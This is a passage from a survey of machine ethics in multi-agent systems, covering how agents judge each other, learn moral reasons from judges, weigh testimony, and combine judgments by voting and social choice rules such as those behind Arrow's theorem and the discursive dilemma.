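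The simulation used the same set of preferences to choose the policies and to score them, so it measures how well Elessar works when it has people's preferences right. Suppose the app wrongly gives Harold's privacy a weight of 1, the same as his other values, instead of 4. Sharing with everyone then has the lowest total loss and the smallest maximum loss, so the app publishes his location. Harold's prohibition wouldn't stop it, since Elessar doesn't enforce norms.

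Frank could get the same result by exaggerating his weight for pleasure. If he gave it as 5 instead of 2, sharing with everyone would again rank best on both counts. Ajmeri and colleagues warn that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones and suggest that sanctions may be necessary.

### Judging what another agent did

An agent that might be exploited has reason to learn how the others behave. *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) describes a procedure that an agent can use both to choose its own actions and to judge those of others. The procedure distinguishes between the good and the right. A theory of the good consists of moral values and rules that rate actions as good or bad, such as "lying is evil". A theory of the right consists of principles for deciding what to do given morals, desires and abilities. For instance, some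 philosophers think it acceptable for a starving orphan to steal an apple from a supermarket, even though stealing is bad.

The procedure has four stages:

1. Awareness: the agent forms beliefs about the situation and determines what it wants.
2. Evaluation: it lists the actions that are possible and those that would satisfy its desires.
3. Goodness: it uses its moral values and rules to find the actions that are moral.
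4. Rightness: it tests the actions against several ethical principles, and a ranking of the principles determines which action is right.

Cointe and colleagues illustrate the last stage with a version of a case Benjamin Constant used against Kant. A fugitive is hiding in B's house. The pursuer, who means to kill the fugitive, asks B where he is and threatens to kill B if B doesn't cooperate. B's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and B wants no trouble with the pursuer. One of B's principles is the doctrine of double effect, which permits some actions with bad side effects if the harm is not intended and the reason for acting is serious enough.

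| Action | Do what some moral rule or desire supports | Avoid what any moral rule forbids | Doctrine of double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied |
| Lie | Satisfied | Violated | Violated |
| Refuse to answer | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

Refusing satisfies all three principles, so it is right under any ranking of them. The table also implies that if B could not refuse, telling the truth would be better than lying under every ranking, because it satisfies every principle that lying does, plus the doctrine of double effect. B would then betray the fugitive, the conclusion Constant found absurd. This result follows from the procedure's inputs, so anyone who rejects it has to dispute how the principles apply to the case.

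An agent judges another by running the procedure that identifies right actions and checking whether the observed action is one of them. Judgments differ in whose beliefs, rules and principles the procedure uses.

| Judgment | What the judge takes from the other agent | What the verdict means |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Only the observed action | Whether the judge would have found the action right in its own position |
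| Partial, with the situation | Beliefs and desires | Whether the action was right by the judge's ethics, given what the other believed and wanted |
| Partial, with the theory of the good | Moral values and rules | Whether the action fits the other's duties, such as a doctor's professional code |
| Partial, with the theory of the right | Ethical principles and their ranking | Whether the other's way of settling conflicts supports the action |
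| Full | Everything | Whether the other followed its own ethics |

Cointe and colleagues implemented the procedure as a logic program about Robin Hood. Robin thinks it moral to give to the poor, and he wants to court Marian and steal from the rich. His first choice is an action that is both moral and desired, but none is available. His second choice is a moral action that he doesn't particularly desire but would have no cause to regret. He believes that Paul is the only poor person around, so the right action for him is to give to Paul.

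Robin then learns that Little John has given money to Peter. In his blind judgment, Little John acted unethically, because Robin doesn't consider Peter poor. But Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When Robin repeats the procedure with Little John's beliefs instead of his own, he judges the gift ethical. His moral rules are the same both times. In the blind judgment, he treated a disagreement about who needed money as a moral failing.

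The program's standard is also strict. It approves only actions that satisfy the highest principle that any available action satisfies, so Robin would judge Little John unethical for merely standing still. Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no degrees of rightness and plan to add them.

Knowing more about the other agent doesn't always make for a better judgment. Suppose Prince John's own rules rate taxing the poor as good and his principles permit it. A fully informed judge would find that he acts ethically when he taxes Paul, because the judge applies only Prince John's own standards. This is useful for checking whether an agent follows the code it claims to follow, but it can't show whether the code is good. Using the other agent's beliefs has a similar drawback, since it excuses careless mistakes as well as honest ones. Robin's second verdict would be the same even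 if Little John had never tried to find out whether Peter was poor.

The model comes from ETHICAA, a French research project on ethics and autonomous agents. In the project's 2017 report, *Models for ethical autonomous agents*, Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues argue that agents with different goals and ethics must be able to justify their decisions so that others can judge them. Agents should also take these judgments into account in their own decisions and build a collective ethics, which may conflict with an individual agent's. The report describes a psychological account of blame that goes beyond judging the action to consider whether the agent caused the violation, whether it did so intentionally and why. Selfish reasons increase the blame, while self-defence reduces it.

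Agents can use these judgments to choose partners. *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* presents a model in which each agent uses its judgments to compute an image of how ethically each of the others behaves, and these images help determine how the agents cooperate. In *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, other researchers use ETHICAA's judging agents to train a learner.

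An agent whose image of another is built on wrong judgments can end a partnership for no good reason. If Robin judges blindly, his opinion of Little John falls with each gift to Peter, and he may stop working with someone who shares his ethics. Robin could clear this up by asking Little John why he chose Peter. But if Robin accepts whatever he hears, Little John can favour a rich friend and claim he thought the friend was poor. A judgment that uses the other agent's beliefs is only as reliable as the evidence for them, which is often mainly what that agent says.

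### Weighing what other agents say

In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) describe a general problem of testimony. An artificial agent receives claims over time from several other agents, some of which may have received them from others. The agent must then adjudicate between its sources to solve an ethical problem based on these claims.

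This problem arises in the smart home when its devices disagree. In the 2019 example, the argument from the sensors was unopposed. If the air sensor and the ventilation system both reported marijuana smoke while a camera reported a burning incense stick, the two arguments would undermine each other, and Dung's definitions alone would give the house no reason to prefer either.

One remedy is to give each report a strength based on how reliable its source is. Say that the air sensor and the ventilation system are each right 80% of the time and the camera 90% of the time, whichever kind of smoke is present, and that the house has no prior reason to expect one or the other. If it simply accepts the strongest report, it believes the camera and concludes that the smoke is incense. If it treats the three reports as independent and combines them by the rules of probability, the odds are:

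(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 16 : 9

This makes marijuana the more likely explanation, at about 64%. The factual conclusion here depends on whether we use only the strongest report or the combined weight of all three, much as the moral conclusion earlier depended on the choice of lifting rule.

The calculation depends on where the reports came from. If the ventilation system only repeats what the air sensor sent it, the house has counted the same evidence twice. Without the duplicate, the odds fall to 4:9, and the probability of marijuana to about 31%. An adjudicator that doesn't trace claims to their origin can therefore mistake a repeated claim for independent evidence. It could avoid this by asking each source what its report is based on, which is one advantage of exchanging reasons over counting reports.

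How sure the house must be before it acts is also a moral question. A 64% chance may justify asking the teenager what is burning, but it is weak grounds for calling the police. Whoever sets these thresholds weighs the harm of a false accusation against that of a missed offence, and the strengths of the reports don't determine how much weight each harm should get.

Mistakes about the sources carry over to the moral decision. If the camera is right only 60% of the time, the probability of marijuana is about 91%, not 64%. A source that lies is worse than an unreliable one because it can choose when to lie. A device that had reported the weather accurately for years would still be an unreliable source on its own manufacturer.

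### A monitor for customer service

*A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype that checks answers in an online customer service chat, from a person or a chatbot, against the company's code of ethics. One software agent extracts the text of an answer and another translates it into logical statements. An evaluating agent applies ethical rules to these statements, and a monitoring agent alerts whoever gave the answer if it breaks a rule.

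Dyoub and colleagues describe a chatbot that answers a customer's question about a product's features by saying that the product is environmentally friendly. They consider this answer unethical because it uses a sensitive but irrelevant slogan to manipulate the customer. Under their rule, an answer is unethical if it contains a sensitive slogan and nothing shows that the slogan is relevant. The evaluating agent has no information about relevance, so it assumes the slogan is irrelevant and judges the answer unethical. If someone adds the fact that the slogan is relevant, the program withdraws its verdict.

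A company's code of ethics usually contains broad principles, such as honesty and confidentiality, which don't specify what to do in each case. When the evaluating agent has no rule for an answer, a human expert labels the answer as ethical or unethical and supplies any further information. A learning algorithm then derives a general rule from the example. People can read these rules, so the monitor can show which rule an answer broke.

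This would count as a blind judgment in Robin Hood's program. The monitor has access to the chatbot's statements but not its reasons for making them, and in the example it extracts only the answer, without the question. If the customer had just asked which product was least harmful to the environment, the slogan would be relevant, but the monitor would still condemn it unless it got the question from another source. The rule also ignores whether the claim is true, so a truthful answer and a false one about the same product would get the same verdict.

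Dyoub and colleagues report testing the prototype on only a very small set of examples, mainly because there is little data on unethical conversations. The program that translates text into logic handles only simple sentences. In the example, the alert goes out after the customer has received the answer, but they suggest that a later version could check answers before the customer sees them.

The design also gives the chatbot no way to contest an alert. The chatbot may have the information that the customer asked about the environment, which would be enough to reverse the verdict.

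## Learning from the reasons others give

When the customer-service monitor flags a slogan in a chatbot's answer, the alert covers only that answer. A chatbot that stores nothing from the alert can use the same slogan with the next customer. To learn from the alert, the chatbot has to store something that also applies to cases nobody has discussed yet.

Most learning agents learn from a reward, a number that rates what they have just done. A delivery robot that receives a reward of −1 can infer that its last move was bad, but not whether the problem was the person it bumped into, the route it took or the time it lost. It has to find out by trying many other moves. Someone who says "you should have stopped, there was a person on the bridge" tells the robot both that it acted wrongly and which fact made the action wrong. If the robot can store that fact as a reason, a single objection can change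 what it does whenever someone is on a bridge.

### Storing a reason as a rule

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes a learning agent that can store reasons in this way. In the paper's example, the agent carries a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out in time. If the agent steps onto a part of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water.

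The agent represents reasons in the default logic of the philosopher John Horty. A default rule X → φ means that fact X is a reason to do φ, though other reasons may override it. The agent may come to hold two such rules:

- δ₁: someone is on the bridge → wait
- δ₂: someone is drowning → rescue them

The priority δ₁ < δ₂ means that the agent follows the rescue rule when it can't follow both rules. The rules and priorities make up the agent's reason theory, which starts empty.

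At each step, the agent gathers its background information W. This contains the morally relevant facts that currently hold, and it also records which duties the agent can't fulfil together. The agent then looks for a set of rules S that an ideal reasoner could act on. Given S, a rule is binding if it meets three conditions:

- Triggered: W and the conclusions of the rules in S imply the rule's premise.
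- Not conflicted: W and the conclusions of the rules in S don't contradict the rule's conclusion.
- Not defeated: no triggered rule with a higher priority has a conclusion that, given W, contradicts this rule's conclusion.

A set of rules S is a proper scenario if it contains exactly the rules that are binding given S. If there are several proper scenarios, just as a graph may have several preferred extensions, the agent picks one at random. It uses the rules in that scenario to build a shield, a filter that blocks every action incompatible with the agent's duties. The learning component chooses among the remaining actions.

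### One correction, step by step

Suppose the agent has both rules but no priority between them. It stands at the northern end of the bridge with someone directly in front of it, and a man is drowning further on. To rescue him, it would have to move down onto the bridge, which it can't do while waiting. W contains the facts that someone is in front of the agent and that a man is drowning, along with the statement that the agent can't both wait and rescue. Both {δ₁} and {δ₂} are proper scenarios. The agent happens to pick {δ₁}, so the shield blocks the downward move and the agent leaves the man in the water.

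A moral judge, which can be a person or a program, now objects. The objection pairs the duty the agent should have followed with the fact that grounded it, in this case (rescue, someone is drowning). The agent adds the corresponding rule if it doesn't already have it, then ranks it above every rule in the scenario it acted on. Here the agent already has δ₂, so it only adds the priority δ₁ < δ₂.

| | Before the correction | After the correction |
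|---|---|---|
| Rules | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁, δ₂ |
| Priority | None | δ₁ < δ₂ |
| Proper scenarios in the dilemma | {δ₁} and {δ₂} | {δ₂} |
| Moves the shield allows | Everything except down, or only down, depending on the random choice | Only down |

{δ₁} is no longer a proper scenario because δ₂ is triggered, has a higher priority and rules out waiting. The agent will now attempt the rescue whenever these facts recur, and an observer can point to the rule and the priority that led it to do so.

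The agent can also learn more from an objection than the judge meant. Suppose the agent has only δ₁, someone is on the bridge, and the drowning man is near the agent's shore. The agent could save him without going near the bridge, but it has no rule about drowning and ignores him. The judge points out the missing reason. The agent adds δ₂ and ranks it above δ₁, because δ₁ was in the scenario it acted on. It has therefore learned to push people off bridges to reach someone who is drowning, although the judge never addressed whether it should.

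The priorities are also fixed, so the judge can't teach the agent that a rescue comes first only when the person in the water is struggling. One version of Horty's logic would allow this by letting reasons determine the priorities, but Baum and colleagues use the simpler version.

### How the agent performed

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) reports the first implementation, called a reason-based artificial moral agent. The agent still uses rewards, but only to learn how to carry out its duties. One neural network learns to deliver the package, another to rescue people, and a third to predict collisions. The reason theory determines which duties apply. A duty not to push anyone restricts the agent's moves while it delivers the package, whereas the rescue network takes control when the agent has a duty to rescue.

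After training the networks on a small grid, Dargasz had a hand-written program act as the judge for 100 episodes. The program taught the agent the rules and the priority of rescue. She then tested the agent in 1,000 episodes. The agent delivered the package every time and carried out a rescue in all 631 episodes in which someone ended up in the water. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times, which matches the number of episodes in which it detected a conflict between its duties.

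For comparison, Dargasz trained an agent on a single reward that combined delivery, rescue and a penalty for pushing. The agent rescued someone in all 874 episodes with a person in the water, and it pushed nobody. It had learned that it could let the person on the bridge move on and still reach the drowning person in time. It also learned where people fell in, and would go there and wait.

On these results, the reward-trained agent behaved better. The reason-based agent followed the priority it had learned from a judge who didn't know how long people could survive in the water. Its rules can't account for probabilities, which mattered even more when Dargasz made collisions and drowning random. She started each trial in the dilemma and gave each collision a 50% chance of pushing the person in. With a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent saved people in 761 of 1,000 trials and pushed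 someone in 456 times. When the chance of drowning rose to 30%, it saved people in only 413 trials and still pushed someone in 450 times. Dargasz argues that the priority remains sound for a judge who doesn't know the odds, but a judge who did might well want the agent to wait.

The stored reasons were more useful when the surroundings changed. Dargasz trained both kinds of agent in a world where people fell into the water from the southern shore, then moved the dangerous spot to one of the bridges. Both agents did badly at first. The reason-based agent made 99 rescues in 396 episodes with someone in the water, and the reward-trained agent made 61 in 791. But the reason-based agent's rules were still correct, so Dargasz only had to train a new rescue network. For the other agent, she had to recalculate how much the moral rewards should count relative to delivery and retrain the whole agent.

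The judge and the agent could also agree on a reason but disagree about what it required. The judge thought the agent should stay off a bridge while anyone was on it, but the agent had learned only to avoid collisions. The judge wanted it to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but it rescued whoever was nearest. The judge kept objecting, but the format of the objections didn't let the judge explain what counted as a rescue, and the agent disregarded them because they named reasons it already had.

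### Judges whose arguments become a reward

*A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2021) keeps the reward but derives it from judging agents that assess what a learner does. These agents are simplified versions of the ones Cointe and colleagues designed. The learners are buildings in a simulated smart grid that decide how much energy to consume, store, buy or share. Each of the four judges represents one moral value: security of supply, affordability, inclusiveness (similar levels of comfort for everyone) or environmental sustainability, which discourages trading with the national grid.

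In this first version, the judges apply logical rules. Each judge labels every part of an action as moral, immoral or neutral, and its score is the number of moral labels divided by the total number of moral and immoral labels. For example, if one judge labels one part moral and two neutral, and another labels one part moral and two immoral, their scores are 1 and 1/3. The learner receives the average, 2/3.

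*AJAR* (2023) describes a framework in which each judge uses an argument graph. The judgment has four steps:

1. The judge removes the arguments whose conditions don't hold in the current situation.
2. It finds the grounded extension of the remaining graph.
3. It counts the accepted arguments that the action was moral and those that it was immoral, and turns the counts into a score.
4. The system combines the judges' scores into one reward.

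Rémy Chaput's thesis chapter *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* gives a hypothetical example of what the graphs add. A building hoards energy, gives it away at the next step and receives a high reward for generosity. The designer can add an argument that the building hoarded energy at the previous step, and let it attack the argument that the building was generous. The generosity argument is then no longer in the grounded extension, so the building no longer gets the high reward. Different values have separate graphs, so an argument about cost cannot attack one about the environment.

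The experiments in the chapter used a small grid of 20 households, 5 offices and a school, and a larger one with 80 households, 20 offices and a school. In some scenarios, only the affordability judge was active at first, and the other three joined at steps 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000. In other scenarios, all four judges were active at first, and three left at those steps. Each scenario had ten runs. The learners' score was their average reward at the end.

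With the logical judges, the learners scored close to 1 when only affordability or only security of supply counted, but about 0.5 when only inclusiveness counted. With the argument graphs, they scored above 0.9 in every scenario. The judges themselves gave these scores, so the results show that the learners could satisfy their judges, including when the set of judges changed, but not that residents would consider the distribution of energy fair.

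The scores also don't show that agents learn better from argument graphs than from logical rules, because the two versions calculate rewards differently. One formula for the argument graphs sets the reward to min(1, (1 + p) / (1 + c)), where p and c are the numbers of accepted arguments for and against the action. A building therefore receives the maximum reward whenever p is at least c, even if several accepted arguments oppose its action.

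Turning arguments into numbers can also hide progress. Suppose a judge approves of a building's consumption only if it is no more than 10% above the average. A building that cuts its excess from 20% to 12% has improved, but its reward doesn't change, so it gets no signal to keep improving.

### Where the reasons end up

| | Reason-based agent | AJAR |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner receives | A duty and the fact that grounds it | One number |
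| Where the reasons are stored | In the agent's own rules | In the judges' graphs |
| What happens when values conflict | The agent detects the conflict and applies a priority | The system combines the scores |
| How people change a lesson | They raise a new objection | They edit the judges and let the learner adapt |

An AJAR learner receives a single number, which doesn't show whether the judges disagreed. If the affordability judge gives an action 0.9 and the sustainability judge gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as if both had given it 0.5. Chaput's chapter acknowledges that the learner therefore can't detect that it faced a dilemma. The chapter proposes sending it all the scores separately, so that each building could settle conflicts according to its user's preferences. This would show which values conflict, but not why a judge disapproved.

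Designers can still look up which arguments were active when the learner received a reward. But Alcaraz describes the judges as supervising the agent during its learning phase. After that, the agent keeps only the behavior that their rewards produced. Anyone who wants to know why it acted a certain way has to reconstruct the reason from the graphs.

AJAR has an advantage at an earlier stage, because its judges test arguments against each other before they reward anything. The reason-based agent doesn't test objections. It stores any reason the judge supplies, good or bad, and can't reply. Its later conduct depends on reasons, but it acquired them by deferring to the judge. To revise in the demanding sense, it would have to reject objections that give bad reasons.

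### Contradictory, mistaken and manipulative teachers

An agent that defers to its teachers can lose duties when they disagree. Suppose one judge has taught the reason-based agent to put rescue first. A second judge sees it push someone off the bridge and objects that it should have waited because someone was there. The agent now ranks each rule above the other, so each defeats the other in the dilemma. No proper scenario contains either rule, and the agent loses both duties in the case the judges cared about. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work, and their published algorithm has no check for it. If the agent deleted both priorities when they clashed, it would at least go back to choosing between the two duties at random.

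The algorithm adds rules and priorities but never removes any, so a mistaken lesson is hard to undo. The format offers a little protection because a judge can only cite facts that are true and that the agent can detect. This excludes invented facts but not irrelevant ones, and it also prevents the judge from pointing out a kind of fact the agent can't already detect. The better safeguard is that people can read the rules and delete bad ones by hand.

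In AJAR, the effect of a faulty judge depends on how the system combines the scores. Under a simple average, a judge that never scores above 0.2 lowers the reward, but the reward still rises when the learner does better on the other values. An alternative is to use the lowest score, so that the learner can't neglect any value. The faulty judge then keeps the reward at or below 0.2, and the learner gets no feedback on the other values as long as their judges give higher scores.

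Chaput proposes avoiding this by picking one judge's score at random, with a probability proportional to 1 minus the score. Low scores then usually determine the reward, but the others sometimes do. This creates a different problem if the faulty judge always gives 0.2. If the other three judges each give 0.7, the expected reward is about 0.46. If the learner improves until they each give 0.9, it falls to about 0.39, because the faulty judge is more likely to be picked. A learner that maximises its average reward would therefore do better by slightly neglecting the other three values.

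Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that choosing how to combine judgments is itself a moral decision. When an agent learns from judges' scores, this choice also determines how much damage a bad judge can do. If the reward is the average of four judges' scores, one dishonest judge can shift it by at most 0.25. If the reward is instead the lowest score, a judge that always gives 0 can stop all learning.

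The reason-based agent is more exposed to manipulation because a single objection can change its priorities. Suppose the courier company acts as the judge and the agent can detect whether a package is late. If the company objects during a rescue that the agent should have made its delivery because the package was late, the agent will put punctuality above saving lives from then on. Dargasz describes the judge as a designated moral authority, such as a group of stakeholders, so the main protection is choosing who may fill that role. The manipulation would at least be visible in the agent's rules, whereas tampering with a reward can be just as effective and leaves no such record in the learner. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) notes that changing only the rewards a learner observes can make it learn a different policy.

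Well-meaning people could also teach the agent something false, because they don't speak in pairs of duties and facts. "You should have pulled him out" leaves out the fact, and "he was drowning!" leaves out the duty. Dargasz's judge avoids this problem because it is a program that outputs complete pairs. A language model could translate ordinary objections into such pairs, but every mistranslation would become a rule, and the algorithm has no step for removing it.

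## Voting and other ways to combine judgments when argument does not settle them

Deliberation doesn't always produce a decision. Black and Atkinson's agents can both move to close the dialogue without agreeing on anything, and Jiminy can end up with several acceptable sets of obligations. A machine that has to act then needs a closing rule to reach a decision despite the remaining disagreement. Jiminy does this by ranking the stakeholders. Other systems take a vote, average numerical scores, or have a moderator draft a statement that everyone can accept.

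A rule for ending deliberation, such as a majority vote, guarantees an answer and stops a single holdout from blocking a decision, as one could if unanimity were required. But a ballot records what each party wants without the reasons for it. A majority that expects to win the vote may also have less need to listen during the discussion.

### A vote among 1.3 million people

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system that uses voting without any deliberation first. It chooses for a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and which must kill one group of people or another. The system is meant only for cases where no technical solution is available and the law doesn't settle the matter. Its data are 18,254,285 comparisons made by 1,303,778 people on Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors two such outcomes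 and asks which they prefer.

The system works in four steps:

1. It collects the comparisons. A list of 23 numbers describes each outcome, including how many doctors, pregnant women or dogs would die and whether they are crossing the road legally.
2. It learns a model of each voter i, which consists of a weight for every feature, written βᵢ. The value of outcome x to the voter is βᵢ·x, the weighted sum of its features. The probability that the voter prefers x to z is Φ(βᵢ·(x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 50% when the values are equal and approaches 100% as the gap grows.
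3. It averages the weights of all voters into a single model, β̄.
4. When a dilemma arises, it uses the averaged model to represent the voters and applies a voting rule.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, in this model, the option with the highest β̄·x is among the winners under every voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. In the last step, the car therefore only has to calculate one score per option, without counting any ballots.

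The choice of voting rule hardly matters at that point because step 3 has already averaged the voters' preferences, taking into account how strong they are. Suppose two voters value outcome A above outcome B by 0.8, and a third values B above A by 2. A would win a majority vote, and would also win with about 53% if each voter's ballot were split according to the probabilities in step 2. But the average gap is 0.13 in favour of B, so the car chooses B.

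Such reversals seem to be rare. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model chose the same outcome as an estimate of the full vote 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure how well the average reproduces the vote, not whether the outcome is morally right. They also depend on the assumption that the individual models are accurate, although each real voter made only about 14 comparisons. In a simulation with invented voters who each made 30 comparisons, the method found the right winner 84.3% of the time.

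*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to this use of the data. Edmond Awad, who worked on both projects, had said the original experiment's purpose was purely descriptive. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that Noothigattu and colleagues call the system's decisions "credible", which doesn't make them ethical.

Noothigattu and colleagues themselves question whether gender and profession should help determine who dies. A voter who is sure that they shouldn't can do little to exclude them. Her weight for profession is zero, the same as if she had never thought about it, and including it in the average only moves the result closer to zero. In a deliberation, she could argue for removing the feature altogether.

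The approach is easier to defend when the voters know the subject. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

### The discursive dilemma

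Voting can also go wrong when the parties vote on reasons as well as actions. Suppose three agents have to decide whether a smart speaker should disclose a recorded conversation. They agree that it should only if the conversation reveals a threat and that kind of threat justifies disclosure.

| | Is there a threat? | Would a threat justify disclosure? | Should the speaker disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
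| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is the discursive dilemma.

If the agents vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, the speaker discloses the conversation. It can explain why, but two of the three agents think it acted wrongly. If they vote only on the conclusion, the speaker stays silent, as the majority wants, but has no good answer when someone asks why. It could say that there was no threat or that a threat wouldn't justify disclosure, but a majority rejects each of these claims.

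The two methods also produce different mistakes. Suppose that both questions have right answers and that each agent independently answers each one correctly 80% of the time. When disclosure is right, a vote on the premises leads to it about 80% of the time, and a vote on the conclusion about 70%. When only one premise is true, a vote on the premises wrongly leads to disclosure about 9% of the time, and a vote on the conclusion about 7%. The choice between the methods therefore depends partly on whether it is worse to withhold information that should be disclosed or to disclose information that should be withheld.

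A vote on the premises also gives agents a reason to lie. Agent 3 doesn't want the speaker to disclose anything, but honest answers lead to disclosure. If Agent 3 falsely says that a threat wouldn't justify disclosure, the second premise fails by two votes to one and the group decides against disclosure.

More discussion might remove the problem. Agent 3 disagrees with agent 1 only about whether there is a threat. If agent 1 can convince agent 3 by pointing to a passage in the recording, agent 3 will support disclosure too, and both methods will give the same answer. A vote on the conclusion alone would not show that agents 2 and 3 object for different reasons.

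List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, show that the dilemma is an instance of a general impossibility. Their theorem covers groups of two or more that judge at least two propositions and the conjunction of the two. No rule for combining the members' judgments meets all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every combination of judgments the members might hold, as long as each member's own judgments are complete and consistent.
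- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are complete and consistent, and include whatever follows from them.

Majority voting on every proposition violates the last condition. Voting on the premises violates systematicity, because the group's judgment on disclosure no longer depends on what the members think about disclosure. Voting only on the conclusion leaves the group without a judgment on the premises. The group could also accept a proposition only if every member accepts it, and otherwise reject it. In the example, the group would then answer no to all three questions, which is consistent. But this rule also violates systematicity, because all the members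 must agree to establish that there is a threat, while one member is enough to establish that there isn't.

The remaining option is to relax universal domain. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that the problem disappears if the members can be lined up so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the middle member on every proposition, so its judgments are consistent if that member's are. The three agents can't be lined up this way, but they could be if agent 3 came to believe in the threat. Deliberation can therefore make a majority vote consistent even without producing full agreement.

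### Arrow's theorem

Parties with more than two options can rank them. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known rules choose three different winners:

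- Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
- Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places. A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
- Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle. The rule ignores the narrowest majority, A over B, so B wins.

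In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule avoids every difficulty of this kind. His theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and it uses four conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
- Collective rationality: the group ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
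- Unanimity: if everyone ranks X above Y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank X and Y against each other.

The only rules that meet all four are dictatorships, in which one person's preference for X over Y always becomes the group's. In *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2009) study a version of these conditions for yes-or-no judgments. Whether a rule can meet them depends on how the propositions are connected.

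Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a rule for rankings has to relax independence to avoid giving some people dictatorial or veto power. Instant runoff relaxes it, so the group's choice between A and C can depend on where voters rank B. In the example with 23 voters, instant runoff ranks A above C. If every voter moved B to last place and kept A and C in the same order, C would beat A by 15 votes to 8.

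A rule's result can also depend on how someone lists the options. In another of their examples, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split evenly between them. The Indian restaurant then wins with 48% under a rule that picks the option with the most first-place votes. Near-duplicates like these are probably more common among a chatbot's possible answers than among restaurants.

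### Can social choice guide a machine's morals?

Conitzer and colleagues want AI developers to use social choice theory, the study of rules for combining people's judgments, because developers already combine them without saying how. Companies commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a score, and the first model learns to give answers that score highly. When people disagree, the score mixes their views in a way that nobody explicitly chose. Some standard versions implicitly use Borda count, which is particularly sensitive to near-duplicate answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of later research, describes conditions under which alignment methods provably violate desirable properties of aggregation.

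One proposal from Conitzer and colleagues is to have a jury rank the answers and combine the rankings by an explicit rule before training begins. Another is to learn a model of each kind of evaluator, use these models to simulate a representative population, and combine the simulated ratings. They expect explicit rules to make systems fairer, more accurate and more widely accepted, since a diverse group is less likely to overlook something important.

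The theory can also help a designer prevent manipulation. Suppose three evaluators would honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6. The average is 5. The first evaluator can bring it down to 4, closer to her own view, by reporting 0 instead of 3. If the system uses the median, the result is 6 whatever she reports, and no evaluator can move the result closer to their own rating by misreporting it.

Baum and Slavkovik reply that social choice can't replace moral reasoning. They distinguish three kinds of aggregation. Value aggregation combines the morally relevant features of an option into an overall evaluation. Choice aggregation combines several people's preferences. Uncertainty aggregation combines evaluations across possible situations and moral views, weighted by how likely each is:

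u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) × v(a, c)

Here v(a, c) is the value that moral view v assigns to option a in situation c, and Pr(c, v) is the joint probability of c and v.

They also divide a moral decision into three stages and apply the stages to a content moderator deciding whether to remove a post with the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child during the Vietnam War.

| Stage | Question | Main kind of aggregation | In the example |
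|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What counts for and against each option? | Value | Removing the post protects the child's dignity but suppresses a historical document |
| Assessment | Which options are permissible? | Uncertainty, if the standard is in doubt | An option may need at least two points in its favour |
| Decision | Which permissible option should the machine carry out? | Choice, if several parties have a say | The platform's users may disagree |

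In the example, leaving the post up has two points in its favour (the photograph is historically important and in the public domain) and one against. Removing it has one point on each side. If an option needs two points in its favour, leaving the post up is the only permissible option. If a single point against an option rules it out, neither is permissible. The result depends on the standard, even though the facts and considerations are the same.

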